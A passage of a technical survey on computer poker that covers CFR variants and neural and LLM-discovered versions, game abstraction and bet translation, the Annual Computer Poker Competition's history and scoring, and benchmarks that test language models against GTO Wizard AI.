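A full iteration of CFR visits every state in the game. Zinkevich and colleagues avoided this by dealing one set of cards at random for each iteration and updating only the information sets possible with those cards. Each iteration then visited only 18,496 of the 1.65 trillion states, and one processor core could do about 750 iterations a second. After 200 million iterations, the algorithm had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet exploitability within the simplified game was below 13 mbb/g.

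In 2009 Marc Lanctot and colleagues extended this idea to players' actions and called the resulting family of methods Monte Carlo CFR. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2018) explains that the main property of these methods is that the sampled values are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, though any one may be far off.

The most widely used version, external sampling, picks the cards and the opponent's actions at random but tries all of the player's own actions. In the queen example, with everyone acting at random, the first player bets a jack in one sample out of twelve. Calling then wins 2, folding loses 1, and an even mix wins 1/2, so the sampled regret for calling is 3/2. The first player bets a king equally often. Calling then loses 2 and the mix loses 3/2, so the regret for calling is −1/2. The average over all samples is (3/2 − 1/2)/12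 = 1/12, the same as in the full calculation.

Another version, outcome sampling, follows only one path through the game, so it can learn from ordinary play without a program that can replay each decision. It divides the results by the probability of sampling that path to keep them unbiased. Results from a path with a one-in-a-thousand chance are therefore multiplied by a thousand, which makes the estimates very noisy.

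### Discounting old mistakes

CFR's early iterations are close to random, and the regrets from them can affect its strategy for a long time. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of a choice between three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration, the player chooses each with equal probability and loses 333,333 on average. The first two actions then have regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, so the player splits almost evenly between them, and each further iteration changes their regrets by only about half a point. It takes 471,407 iterations before the player always chooses the second action.

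One remedy, linear CFR, gives iteration *t* a weight of *t*, so later iterations count for more. It needs 970 iterations in the same example. Brown and Sandholm's preferred version, discounted CFR, multiplies positive regrets by *t*^1.5/(*t*^1.5 + 1) after iteration *t*. The factor is 1/2 after the first iteration, 8/9 after the fourth and 1,000/1,001 after the hundredth. Discounted CFR also halves negative regrets after every iteration, which lets an action that looked bad early on recover quickly. Its average strategy gives iteration *t* a weight of *t*².

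Brown and Sandholm compared Discounted CFR and Linear CFR with CFR+, an earlier variant that resets negative regrets to zero. They used four no-limit hold'em situations from Libratus, each starting on the turn or the river, and a small version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. Discounted CFR usually did two or three times better than CFR+ on the hold'em situations and about the same on Goofspiel. Linear CFR did particularly well when the pot was $500 and the players could still bet nearly $20,000, because a bad all-in bet is a very large mistake there. It did poorly on Goofspiel, which probably has no comparable blunders. Linear weighting also improved Monte Carlo CFR in two river situations, but CFR+'s changes give no benefit when combined with sampling.

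### Predicting the next iteration

Another way to speed up CFR is to predict the next iteration's regrets, most simply by assuming they will match the last iteration's. Take the earlier regrets of 3, 1 and −2, and suppose these totals already include −1, 2 and 0 from the latest iteration. A predictive method counts that iteration again, giving 2, 3 and −2, so it chooses A 40% of the time and B 60%. This lets it respond sooner to a change in the opponent's play.

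Prediction can also improve the worst-case guarantee. Plain CFR's error bound shrinks as 1/√*T* after *T* iterations, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many iterations. *Stable-Predictive Optimistic Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Farina, Brown and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version of CFR with a better rate, 1/*T*^(3/4), which takes only about 22 times as many. On poker situations from Libratus, it was faster than plain CFR but slower than discounted CFR, even though discounted CFR guarantees only the 1/√*T* rate.

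Predictive CFR+, which Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Sandholm published in 2021, was the fastest method on most benchmark games, though not on those based on poker. Its worst-case convergence rate is still 1/√*T*. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) traces this slow worst case to the size of the accumulated regrets. When these are large, one more iteration barely changes the strategy. In predictive CFR+ they can shrink, so the strategy swings more widely and the opponent's predictions get worse.

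Zhang and colleagues modified the method so that the overall size of the regrets never decreases. This gives a convergence rate of 1/*T*, so ten times the accuracy takes only ten times as many iterations. For games with several decisions in a row, their proof requires an equilibrium that reaches every decision point with positive probability, and the bound includes constants that depend on the game. No method was best in all of the tests, which used Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice, Goofspiel, a small version of Battleship and a three-by-three matrix game.

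The latest strategy also approached equilibrium in most of the variants that Zhang and colleagues tested, though not in discounted CFR or predictive CFR+, and it often did so much faster than the average strategy. The latest strategy's error seemed to shrink by a constant factor with each iteration, which nobody has yet explained theoretically. Averaging may therefore be less important for the newest methods than for the original one.

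*GPU-CFR* (2026) describes an 80-fold speedup from compiling the game in advance into a fixed set of operations for a graphics card.

### Replacing the tables with neural networks

Sampling reduces the work per iteration, but the tables of regrets and average strategies still need an entry for every information set. In 2018 two groups replaced the tables with neural networks, which can estimate regrets for hands missing from their training data by using similar hands. Li and colleagues used one network for regrets and another for the average strategy. Their method came close to ordinary CFR on one-card poker and a version of Leduc with more than ten million states, and did much better than a standard reinforcement learning method.

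*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep CFR to handle larger poker games. The method collects sampled regrets from each iteration and trains a new network on them, without grouping similar hands in advance. It was the first version of CFR without tables to succeed in large games. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removed the average-strategy network, which eliminated one source of error. The simpler version was less exploitable in poker and beat Deep CFR head to head.

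Discounted and predictive variants were harder to combine with neural networks. They build each iteration's regrets from the previous total, while Deep CFR refits its network to samples from all iterations. Counterfactual regrets are also hard for a network to learn because they are multiplied by the probability that the opponent reaches a situation, which can vary by many orders of magnitude. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) dropped that multiplier and trained each new network on the previous network's discounted output plus fresh samples. They used another network to estimate the value of each state and so reduce the noise from outcome sampling.

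Xu and colleagues' two methods improved faster than earlier neural versions of CFR on most of eight small games. They also tested the methods on flop hold'em, which ends after the second betting round, against five opponents that followed fixed rules. The new methods won an average of 11.6 and 11.3 chips, while two earlier neural methods lost an average of 2.0 and 7.8. But the opponents were fairly simple, and Xu and colleagues did not measure exploitability in this larger game.

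### Using a language model to find new variants

Researchers designed all of these variants by hand. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) partly automated the job using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions become the starting points for further changes. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could change how CFR+ accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. The score was exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel and liar's dice.

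The search produced an algorithm called VAD-CFR. The researchers compared it with seven existing methods, including discounted and predictive CFR, on the four training games and fourteen others. It had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and was among the top three on the rest.

They then removed parts of the algorithm to see which mattered. The most important was a rule that leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy. Without it, exploitability on the unseen games was typically about 100 times higher. Faster discounting of negative regrets and a form of prediction were also important. Two other features, one that tracks how much the regrets fluctuate and one that boosts new regrets, helped on the training games but made much less difference elsewhere.

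WOP-CFR, a simpler version of VAD-CFR with only the three important parts, had the lowest exploitability on 14 of the 18 games. Its exploitability was typically about six times higher than VAD-CFR's on the training games but a quarter lower on the others. Much of VAD-CFR's extra complexity had evidently been fitted to the four games used to score it.

The useful parts resemble earlier ideas. For example, Discounted CFR already halves negative regrets at each iteration, and WOP-CFR's factor falls only from a half to a third over 1,000 iterations. The 500-iteration delay is half the length of the test runs and may need adjusting for longer or shorter ones. A run stopped before the delay ends would have no average strategy to return.

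Li, Schultz and colleagues report results from a single search and have no proof that the new algorithms converge. Because they calculated exploitability exactly, they tested only games with fewer than 350,000 information sets, less than a tenth as many as Rhode Island hold'em has.

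## Solving a smaller version of the game

Before 2015, hold'em was too large to solve directly, even with CFR, so nearly every strong program played from the solution to a smaller game. Johanson calls this procedure abstraction-solving-translation. The programmers first design a simplified version of hold'em, called an abstraction, and then solve it, usually with CFR. During a match, the program finds the situation in the abstraction that corresponds to the real one and looks up what to do there.

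### Grouping similar hands

A card abstraction sorts hands into groups called buckets, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way. The simplest method uses hand strength, the probability of beating a random opposing hand at the showdown. Before the river, this probability is an average over all the shared cards still to come. Programmers can rank hands by their average strength and divide them into equal-sized buckets.

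A hand's average strength doesn't show how the hand might develop. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) compares a pair of fours, with an average strength of 0.570, to a jack and ten of the same suit, at 0.575. The fours usually finish close to their average, while the jack and ten usually finish either strong or weak, so a player learns much more about them from the shared cards. Averaging the square of the strength partly fixes this. A hand that always ends at 0.5 then scores 0.25, while one that ends at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability scores 0.41.

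In 2007 Gilpin and colleagues began comparing hands by histograms of how they might develop. Johanson and colleagues measure the difference between two histograms by earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one into the other if the bars were piles of earth. By this measure, the pair of fours is 3.1 from a pair of sixes and 6.2 from the jack and ten. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby hands into buckets. It would put the fours with the sixes, and the jack and ten with a suited king and queen. Grouping by average strength would instead put the fours with the jack and ten.

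On the river there are no cards to come, so each histogram is a single bar. Johanson and colleagues instead describe a river hand by its chances against each of eight groups of opposing hands. The same measure works before the flop, where the fours beat a pair of eights or better only 18% of the time and the jack and ten beat one 32% of the time. Clustering the river means sorting 2.4 billion combinations of private and shared cards into anywhere from a thousand to a million buckets.

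### Forgetting earlier cards

If a program remembers its bucket from every round, ten buckets per round make 10,000 possible sequences by the river. Since 5,670 betting sequences lead to a decision there, the river has 56.7 million information sets, nearly all of those in the abstraction. Dividing hands more finely before the flop multiplies that number again.

Imperfect recall avoids this by having the program remember the betting but discard its earlier buckets and sort its hand afresh in each round. Far fewer betting sequences lead to decisions in the early rounds, so giving up one river bucket makes room for nine on the turn or 81 on the flop. With the same 57 million information sets, Johanson and colleagues could use 169 buckets before the flop, enough to separate every starting hand, and 9,000 in each later round. This reduced the number of river buckets by a tenth and increased the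 number of flop buckets from 100 to 9,000.

Forgetting also removes CFR's guarantee, and the abstraction may not even have an equilibrium. In *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues give a small game that has none. The first player says "left" or "right". The second player can drop out and lose one point, or play on, forget the word and try to repeat it, winning two points for a correct answer and losing ten for a wrong one. One good plan is to drop out after "left" and otherwise answer "right", but a first player who knew the plan would always say "left". The second player can guarantee no more than −1, but the first player cannot keep the second player's average below +½. In a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium, those two numbers would be equal.

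Waugh and colleagues used imperfect recall anyway, and their program won both a limit and a no-limit event at the 2008 computer poker competition.

### Choosing bets and translating them

No-limit programs also had to leave out most bet sizes. A common abstraction allowed players only to fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all-in. Brown and Sandholm (2015) point out in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* that choosing the sizes is a circular problem, because it is hard to know which bets matter without solving the game, and nobody can solve the game without first leaving some out.

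An opponent can still bet any amount, so the program needs a rule for translating each real bet into one it has a reply to. *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) describes the usual rule at the time, which picked the bet closest in ratio, so the boundary between two bets was the square root of their product.

Suppose the pot is $100 on the river and each player has $900 left. The boundary between a pot-sized bet and all-in is √(100 × 900) = $300. A check counts as a bet of $1, so the lower boundary is $10, and the program responds to everything between $10 and $300 as if it were $100. Suppose also that its hand can beat only a bluff, and that it calls a $100 bet half the time, which makes a $100 bluff break even. An opponent who knows the boundaries can choose among these bets:

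| Real bet | Average result of a bluff | Average result with a winning hand |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | +$25 | +$125 |
| $100 | $0 | +$150 |
| $150 | −$25 | +$175 |

The opponent should bet $50 as a bluff and $150 with a winning hand, gaining $25 either way compared with betting $100. The bet size reveals whether the opponent is bluffing, but the program responds to both sizes in the same way. The opponent can do this without knowing the rest of the program's strategy. Schnizlein and colleagues could estimate a program's boundaries within 100 hands.

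They also built an opponent that ignored its own cards. On the flop it bet the largest amount the program would treat as a pot-sized bet, and on the turn the smallest amount the program would treat as all-in. The program responded as though the pot were much smaller than it was, and folded too often. The program lost $27 a hand with a big blind of $2. For comparison, the winner of the previous no-limit competition, which used the same kind of translation, had beaten the runner-up by 22 cents a hand.

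The remedy was to choose at random between the two nearest bets, with probabilities that depend on the real size. Against Schnizlein and colleagues' version, the opponent that ignored its cards lost more than $5 a hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, later found a less exploitable formula. With bets measured in multiples of the pot, a bet of *x* between two allowed sizes *A* and *B* counts as *A* with probability

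(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / [(*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)]

In the example, the $150 bet has *x* = 1.5, *A* = 1 and *B* = 9, so the program treats it as a pot-sized bet three times in four and as all-in otherwise. If the program calls a pot-sized bet half the time and a $900 all-in bet one time in ten, the rates at which bluffs of those sizes break even, it will call the $150 bet with probability ¾ × ½ + ¼ × 1/10 = 40%. A $150 bluff also breaks even at that rate.

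Most leading teams adopted this formula, but *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) called translation a significant weakness that left even the best no-limit programs highly exploitable by clever bet sizing.

### When a finer abstraction is worse

Researchers expected that a finer abstraction would give a less exploitable strategy. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues tested this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009) using Leduc poker, which has a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and then one shared card is dealt. The table gives the first player's exploitability in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. "Full game" in a row means no abstraction. With any other view, all a player learns about the shared card is whether it matches their own.

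| Player's view of their private card | Opponent's view in the game solved | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Jack and queen merged | Jack and queen merged | 272 |
| All three ranks distinct | All three ranks distinct | 360 |
| Full game | All three ranks distinct | 491 |
| All three ranks merged | Full game | 219 |
| All three ranks distinct | Full game | 55 |

Separating the jack from the queen for both players made the strategy more exploitable. Adding bets could do the same. In a no-limit version where all-in was the only bet, adding a pot-sized bet raised exploitability from 238 to 373. Because a game can have many equilibria, Waugh and colleagues checked whether the card result came from the solver finding a bad one. Even the best equilibrium with all three ranks distinct was still exploitable for 358.

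Making an abstraction finer can make its solution worse in the full game. Suppose one player chooses between two actions and the other has four possible replies. Action A pays the first player 7, 2, 8 or 0, depending on the reply, and action B pays 7, 10, 5 or 6. If the abstraction includes only action B and the third reply, the solution is to play B, which pays at least 5 in the full game. Adding A to the abstraction changes the solution to A, because A pays 8 against the third reply. But in the full game the other player can choose the fourth reply, which the abstraction left out, and A then pays 0.

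This also explains the odd results in the table. A player who couldn't see their own card until the shared card arrived, but who prepared for an opponent with no abstraction, was less exploitable than a player with no abstraction who prepared for an abstracted opponent.

Results were more encouraging in limit hold'em, where Johanson and colleagues tested several kinds of card abstraction in 2011 and found that larger versions of each consistently produced less exploitable strategies. In *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, Kroer and Sandholm later proved limits on how badly an approximate equilibrium from an abstraction can do in the original game, but they still described abstraction as poorly understood.

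### Overfitting

The 2011 tests also showed that as CFR ran, its strategy kept getting closer to equilibrium in the abstraction, but after a while it became more exploitable in real hold'em. Johanson and colleagues compared this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) found that more computing time eventually made strategies more exploitable in two abstractions of 57 million information sets. With ten buckets per round and perfect recall, exploitability fell to 277 mbb/g in about 45 minutes, then rose to 305. With 9,000 buckets and imperfect recall, it fell to 241 within an hour, then rose to 289.

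Changing the payoffs in the game being solved could even make the resulting strategy slightly less exploitable in the real game. In one of the 2011 experiments, raising the winner's payoffs by 4% reduced exploitability from 267 to 261 mbb/g. Johanson and colleagues suggested that the change might mask some of the errors caused by abstraction, but they had no firm explanation.

### Training against a best response

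Waugh and colleagues had proved that a finer abstraction cannot hurt a player if the opponent has no abstraction. The solution is then the least exploitable strategy that the player's abstraction allows. They considered this approach impractical for large poker games. In limit hold'em, the opponent's side alone would have needed 140 terabytes of memory.

In 2012, Johanson and colleagues introduced a way around this called CFR-BR. One side uses CFR within an abstraction, and its opponent plays a best response in the full game. The best response doesn't need to be stored, because the computer can recompute it when needed. But computing a full best response at every iteration would have taken far too long, so they split the hand in two. In the first two betting rounds, the opponent uses CFR with every hand kept distinct. At each iteration, the program then deals one flop and turn, computes a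 best response for just the last two rounds, updates both strategies and discards the best response. The opponent's side needs about one gigabyte of memory.

The proof that this works assumes perfect recall, but CFR-BR also did well with imperfect recall. The table shows exploitability in real limit hold'em, in mbb/g, for strategies from the same abstractions.

| Card abstraction | Information sets | CFR | CFR-BR |
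|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets per round, perfect recall | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets per later round, imperfect recall | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean's 2011 competition entry | 5.8 billion | 104 | 37 |

Much of the exploitability had therefore come from how researchers solved the abstractions rather than from the abstractions themselves. With CFR-BR, a strategy with only two buckets per round, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, was exploitable for 218 mbb/g, which made it less exploitable than five of the seven programs from the 2010 competition.

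CFR-BR also gave researchers a better way to compare abstractions. In 2013, Johanson and colleagues tested clustering with perfect recall and with imperfect recall. Under ordinary CFR, the resulting strategies were about equally exploitable, at 283 and 282 mbb/g, but under CFR-BR imperfect recall did better, at 65 against 84. This agreed with their matches, in which the CFR strategy with imperfect recall beat the one with perfect recall by 25 mbb/g. When the program forgot its earlier buckets but kept the old number in each round, CFR-BR reached only 90, so the gain came from moving buckets to the earlier rounds.

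The safer CFR-BR strategies did worse in direct play, where those from the two smaller abstractions in the table lost to their CFR counterparts by roughly 25 and 18 mbb/g. An equilibrium of the abstraction can't lose to any other strategy within it, but CFR-BR gives up some of that advantage to guard against opponents that don't use an abstraction. Ordinary CFR could still be the better choice for a competition against other programs that used abstractions.

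To solve the game, though, Johanson and colleagues needed low exploitability. They were aiming for 1 mbb/g and hoped to reach it by simplifying only the river. In 2012 they ran CFR-BR on an abstraction that kept every hand distinct through the turn and used just over two million buckets on the river. The run took about two terabytes of memory and 1,024 processor cores. The last four exploitability measurements were 28.7, 27.9, 27.2 and 26.6 mbb/g, and Johanson estimates that a longer run might have reached 25. The group concluded that their abstraction technique could not reach 1 mbb/g with a game of the size they could handle.

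## The Annual Computer Poker Competition

Until 2011 nobody could calculate how exploitable a hold'em program was, so researchers mostly judged programs by playing them against each other. From 2006 they did this at the Annual Computer Poker Competition (ACPC), which ran alongside the yearly conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

### Games and entrants

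Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* lists five entrants in the first year, all playing heads-up limit. The University of Alberta entered Hyperborean, Carnegie Mellon entered GS2, Monash University entered Monash BPP, Teppo Salonen entered BluffBot and Morten Lynge entered Teddy. One event ranked programs by their total winnings, with 40,000 hands between each pair, and the other by the number of opponents they beat, with 12,000. Hyperborean won both. According to the University of Alberta's *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips*, GS2 played only in the second event, which allowed more time, because it needed about a minute to compute its strategies.

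The organizers added heads-up no-limit in 2007, when AAAI expected 28 teams from ten countries. They tried six-player limit in 2008, switched to three-player limit in 2009, and added a three-player version of Kuhn poker in 2014. In 2015, a three-player Kuhn competition replaced the regular one. AAAI had moved its conference forward by six months, and the organizer, Waugh (2014), explained in *2015 three-player Kuhn competition* that this left too little time to build substantially new programs.

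### Duplicate play and the arithmetic of luck

One hand of heads-up limit has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so after *n* hands the 95% interval extends

1.96 × 5,000 / √*n*

mbb/g on either side of the measured win rate. After 100,000 hands, that is still 31 mbb/g either way. By the same formula, a measured edge of 50 mbb/g is distinguishable from zero after about 38,000 hands.

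A program with a true edge of 50 mbb/g has only an even chance of a significant result after 38,000 hands, because its measured win rate will fall below 50 half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 78,000 hands. Measuring a win rate to within 1 mbb/g would take 96 million hands, roughly twice the 50 million or so that Card Player reported for the entire 2014 competition.

Duplicate play gets more information from each hand by having two programs play a series of hands, then replay the same cards with the seats swapped. Suppose program A is dealt aces against program B's kings and wins 20 big blinds. In the replay, B has the aces and wins 16. A is ahead by 4 big blinds over the two hands, and the luck of being dealt aces has canceled out. Some luck remains because both programs choose some of their actions at random.

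If the two results have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is (1 + *ρ*) times what it would be for two unrelated hands. A correlation of −0.5 therefore halves the number of hands needed.

In 2006 each match lasted 1,000 hands, and the organizers reset the programs after every match so they could not remember the cards. Each two programs played 40,000 hands against each other, in twenty duplicate pairs of matches. Hyperborean beat BluffBot by 51 mbb/g, with a standard error of 17. Without duplicate play, a standard deviation of 5,000 mbb would have given a standard error of 25. A correlation of −0.5 between the results of paired matches would produce about this reduction, although twenty pairs give only a rough estimate. Matches involving the weaker programs had standard errors of up to 43.

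### Two ways to pick a winner

In most years the organizers scored the same game in two ways. Under total bankroll, the program with the highest average winnings against the whole field won. Under instant runoff, they removed the program with the lowest winnings, recalculated the others' winnings without it, and repeated this until one program was left.

The 2008 no-limit event shows how much this can matter. Each pair of programs played 100,000 hands. The table gives average winnings in mbb/g, based on the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008).

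| Program | All four programs | Without Ballarat | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2-Beta | +1,378 | −618 | – |
| BluffBot 3.0 | +1,023 | +251 | −109 |
| Hyperborean08 | +954 | +367 | +109 |
| Ballarat | −3,355 | – | – |

Tartanian2-Beta, from Carnegie Mellon, won 5,371 mbb/g from Ballarat, more than twice as much as either of the other two top finishers did, but it lost more than 600 mbb/g to each of them. It would have won the competition on total bankroll, but it came third because only the runoff counted that year. Hyperborean08 won despite having the lowest bankroll of the three.

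The 2008 limit event had separate prizes for winnings and for opponents beaten. GS4-Beta, another Carnegie Mellon program, came first on winnings with 201 mbb/g but only fifth on opponents beaten. It lost to each of the next four programs by between 20 and 36 mbb/g and made up for these losses by winning about 700 mbb/g from each of the two weakest. One of Alberta's entries beat all eight of its opponents but came third on winnings.

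A runoff favors programs that rarely lose to any opponent, such as those that approximate an equilibrium. Total bankroll scoring favors programs that win the most from weak opponents, which is how PULPO won in 2010 despite being highly exploitable. Total bankroll results also depend on which other programs enter. In 2006 BluffBot beat Monash BPP, Monash BPP beat Teddy, and Teddy beat BluffBot, so adding a program similar to any one of the three would have helped one of the other two and hurt the other.

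Baby Tartanian8, Carnegie Mellon's no-limit program, won both the total bankroll and runoff competitions in 2016. It used to be a popular example of the two rules disagreeing, because Spice (2016), in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*, reported that it had come first on total bankroll but third in the runoff. The top four programs had been so close that the organizers ran extra matches to separate them. Six months later Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, announced that these matches had all used the same sequence of cards, because the random seeds were 64 bits long and the dealing program expected 32. Repeating the same deals does not average out the luck in them, and Waugh estimated that the extra matches were worth a sample of about two. New matches put Baby Tartanian8 first, Slumbot second and Act1 third, and the order was statistically significant.

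The 2017 results are a sounder example. PokerBot5 won 327 mbb/g against the whole field, less than 3 mbb/g behind the winner, Intermission. In the runoff it came fifth, losing an average of 209 mbb/g to the four programs above it. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) reports only about 65% confidence in the order of the top two on total bankroll, and playing enough hands to settle it would have cost too much.

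### Winners and methods

Alberta's programs won 26 of the 45 events held from 2006 to 2014. The table shows the winners of the heads-up events in the even-numbered years.

| Year | Limit, total bankroll | Limit, runoff | No-limit, total bankroll | No-limit, runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Hyperborean | Hyperborean (opponents beaten) | – | – |
| 2008 | GS4-Beta | Hyperborean (opponents beaten) | – | Hyperborean |
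| 2010 | PULPO | Rockhopper | Tartanian4 | Hyperborean |
| 2012 | Slumbot | Slumbot | Little.Rock | Hyperborean |
| 2014 | Escabeche | – | Tartanian7 | Tartanian7 |

Hobbyists did well against the universities. In 2010, Marv Andersen's PULPO and David Lin's Rockhopper, both individual entries, won the two heads-up limit events (University of Alberta, 2010). Alberta won both three-player events that year.

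The leading programs of 2006 already relied on game theory. Hyperborean grew out of the linear-programming work of 2003, and BluffBot and GS2 built on the same ideas. After Alberta published CFR in 2007, other teams gradually adopted it. Eric Jackson, an independent programmer, used it for Slumbot, the 2012 limit champion. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the Alberta team, Jackson used low-end machines while Alberta used supercomputers. Slumbot kept its data on disk instead of in memory. The computation took four months, but the extra space let Slumbot distinguish many more hands than its rivals could. By 2014, CFR was the most commonly used equilibrium-finding algorithm, according to *Tartanian7* by Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, who spread it across many computers to build that year's no-limit champion.

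Other methods could still win. The University of Auckland reported that its program Sartre, which chose its actions by looking up similar past situations, won a three-player limit event in 2011. Little.Rock won the 2012 no-limit bankroll event by taking many chips from weak entrants, although Hyperborean did not lose a match to anyone.

Exploiting opponents had become harder in limit hold'em. Alberta's 2012 bankroll entry generated new strategies during play to win more from particular opponents. It came fourth, and in many matches the team's approximate equilibrium strategy would have done better. The IEEE Spectrum article suggests that many of the other entrants also played close to equilibrium, which left little to exploit.

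By 2014 the limit field was so close that the organizers dropped the runoff and ranked programs only by total bankroll. By the formula above, separating two programs that are 5 mbb/g apart takes 3.8 million hands, or about half that with effective duplicate play. The University of Alberta notes that the 2014 no-limit runoff also could not separate Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot by a statistically significant margin.

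### The end of the competition

The last competition was in 2018, but records of it are sparse. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) write in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that the ACPC was discontinued that year and name Slumbot as its final champion. The organizers' forum, *Annual Computer Poker Competition*, has calls for entries for 2016 and 2017 but none for 2018, and the last results posted there are from November 2017.

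The competition had two growing problems. The 2017 results came out months late, which Waugh attributed to the work of running the event within its budget. The competition's limits on computing power also no longer suited the best programs. Baby Tartanian8 was a larger program reduced to fit within 200 gigabytes, and it had to do without sophisticated calculation during play. Provost and colleagues point out that the competition ended just as programs that did most of their computation during play were overtaking those that looked up a stored strategy.

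### Slumbot as a standing opponent

Slumbot took over part of the competition's role. In 2021 Jackson opened a public interface that lets anyone's program play against Slumbot, and researchers have used the bot as a common opponent since.

In a typical case, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2022) report in *DecisionHoldem* that their program won more than 730 mbb/g from Slumbot over about 20,000 hands in November 2021. That is a small sample for poker, but the margin would be significant even if the standard deviation of a no-limit hand were 50 big blinds. They also report winning more than 700 mbb/g from OpenStack, a reproduction of DeepStack, over about 2,000 hands, but that result is significant only if the standard deviation is below about 16 big blinds.

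A big win over Slumbot doesn't show how well a program would do against other opponents. Slumbot plays from an abstraction with a limited set of bets, and Provost and colleagues warn that this leaves it open to exploitation. A program that happens to exploit this weakness could win far more from Slumbot than a stronger program that plays close to equilibrium.

GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker-training software, now offers its own program as an alternative. GTO Wizard AI computes its strategy during play, and in 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The company opened it to other researchers' programs in March 2026, using the ACPC's old no-limit rules, with blinds of 50 and 100 and stacks of 20,000. A statistical correction for luck cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Provost and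 colleagues describe the program's exploitability as close to zero, but nobody can calculate an exact figure for full no-limit.

### Testing language models

Most of the new players on these benchmarks are general-purpose language models. Provost and colleagues tested 14 model configurations for 5,000 hands each, describing each situation in text and giving the models no calculators or other tools. The best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 160 ± 30 mbb/g. GPT-5.4 lost 178, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204, and GPT-4, from 2023, lost 1,362.

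A player who always folded lost 646 mbb/g in the same test, less than the usual 750 because the opponent sometimes folds first. GPT-4o and Grok 4 lost about as much as this player, and GPT-4 lost more than twice as much.

Some of the mistakes were very basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. It also re-raised before the flop only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. GTO Wizard AI plays close to equilibrium and does not adapt to its opponents, so it could not fully exploit these mistakes. The models are therefore probably much more exploitable than their losses suggest.

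The newest results come from *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), based on tests run in April and May 2026. Li and colleagues wrote a library of poker advice and a program that selects the parts relevant to each decision. The program classifies the shared cards, the player's hand and the betting so far. It also gives each hand a budget for how much betting it can support, which shrinks with every bet, and uses the remainder to narrow the choice to a few reasonable actions. The language model then picks one. The table shows results against GTO Wizard AI in mbb/g, with one standard error as Li and colleagues report it. They played at least 5,000 hands in each of their own tests.

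| Language model | Playing unaided | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| None (always takes the first permitted action) | – | −132 ± 19 |

The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together did better than either. GPT-5.5's improvement of 75 mbb/g is about 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. Claude Opus 4.7's improvement is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be luck. The unaided result for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Provost and colleagues, who gave its margin as ±86. The ±44 in the table is the standard error if ±86 was a 95% interval, but Li and colleagues carried over the margins for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 unchanged, so the error bars may not all be comparable.

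Li and colleagues also conclude that all three assisted models outperform Slumbot, because they lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. They acknowledge that this comparison is indirect. Slumbot played its match in 2022, and GTO Wizard AI may have changed since then. Losing less to GTO Wizard AI also does not guarantee that a model would beat Slumbot head to head. Much of the assisted models' skill comes from the advice, which experienced players wrote after years of studying solutions computed by specialized poker software.

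Cost keeps these samples small. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours. At that price, the 38,000 hands needed to detect a 50 mbb/g edge in limit hold'em without correcting for luck would cost almost $15,000.

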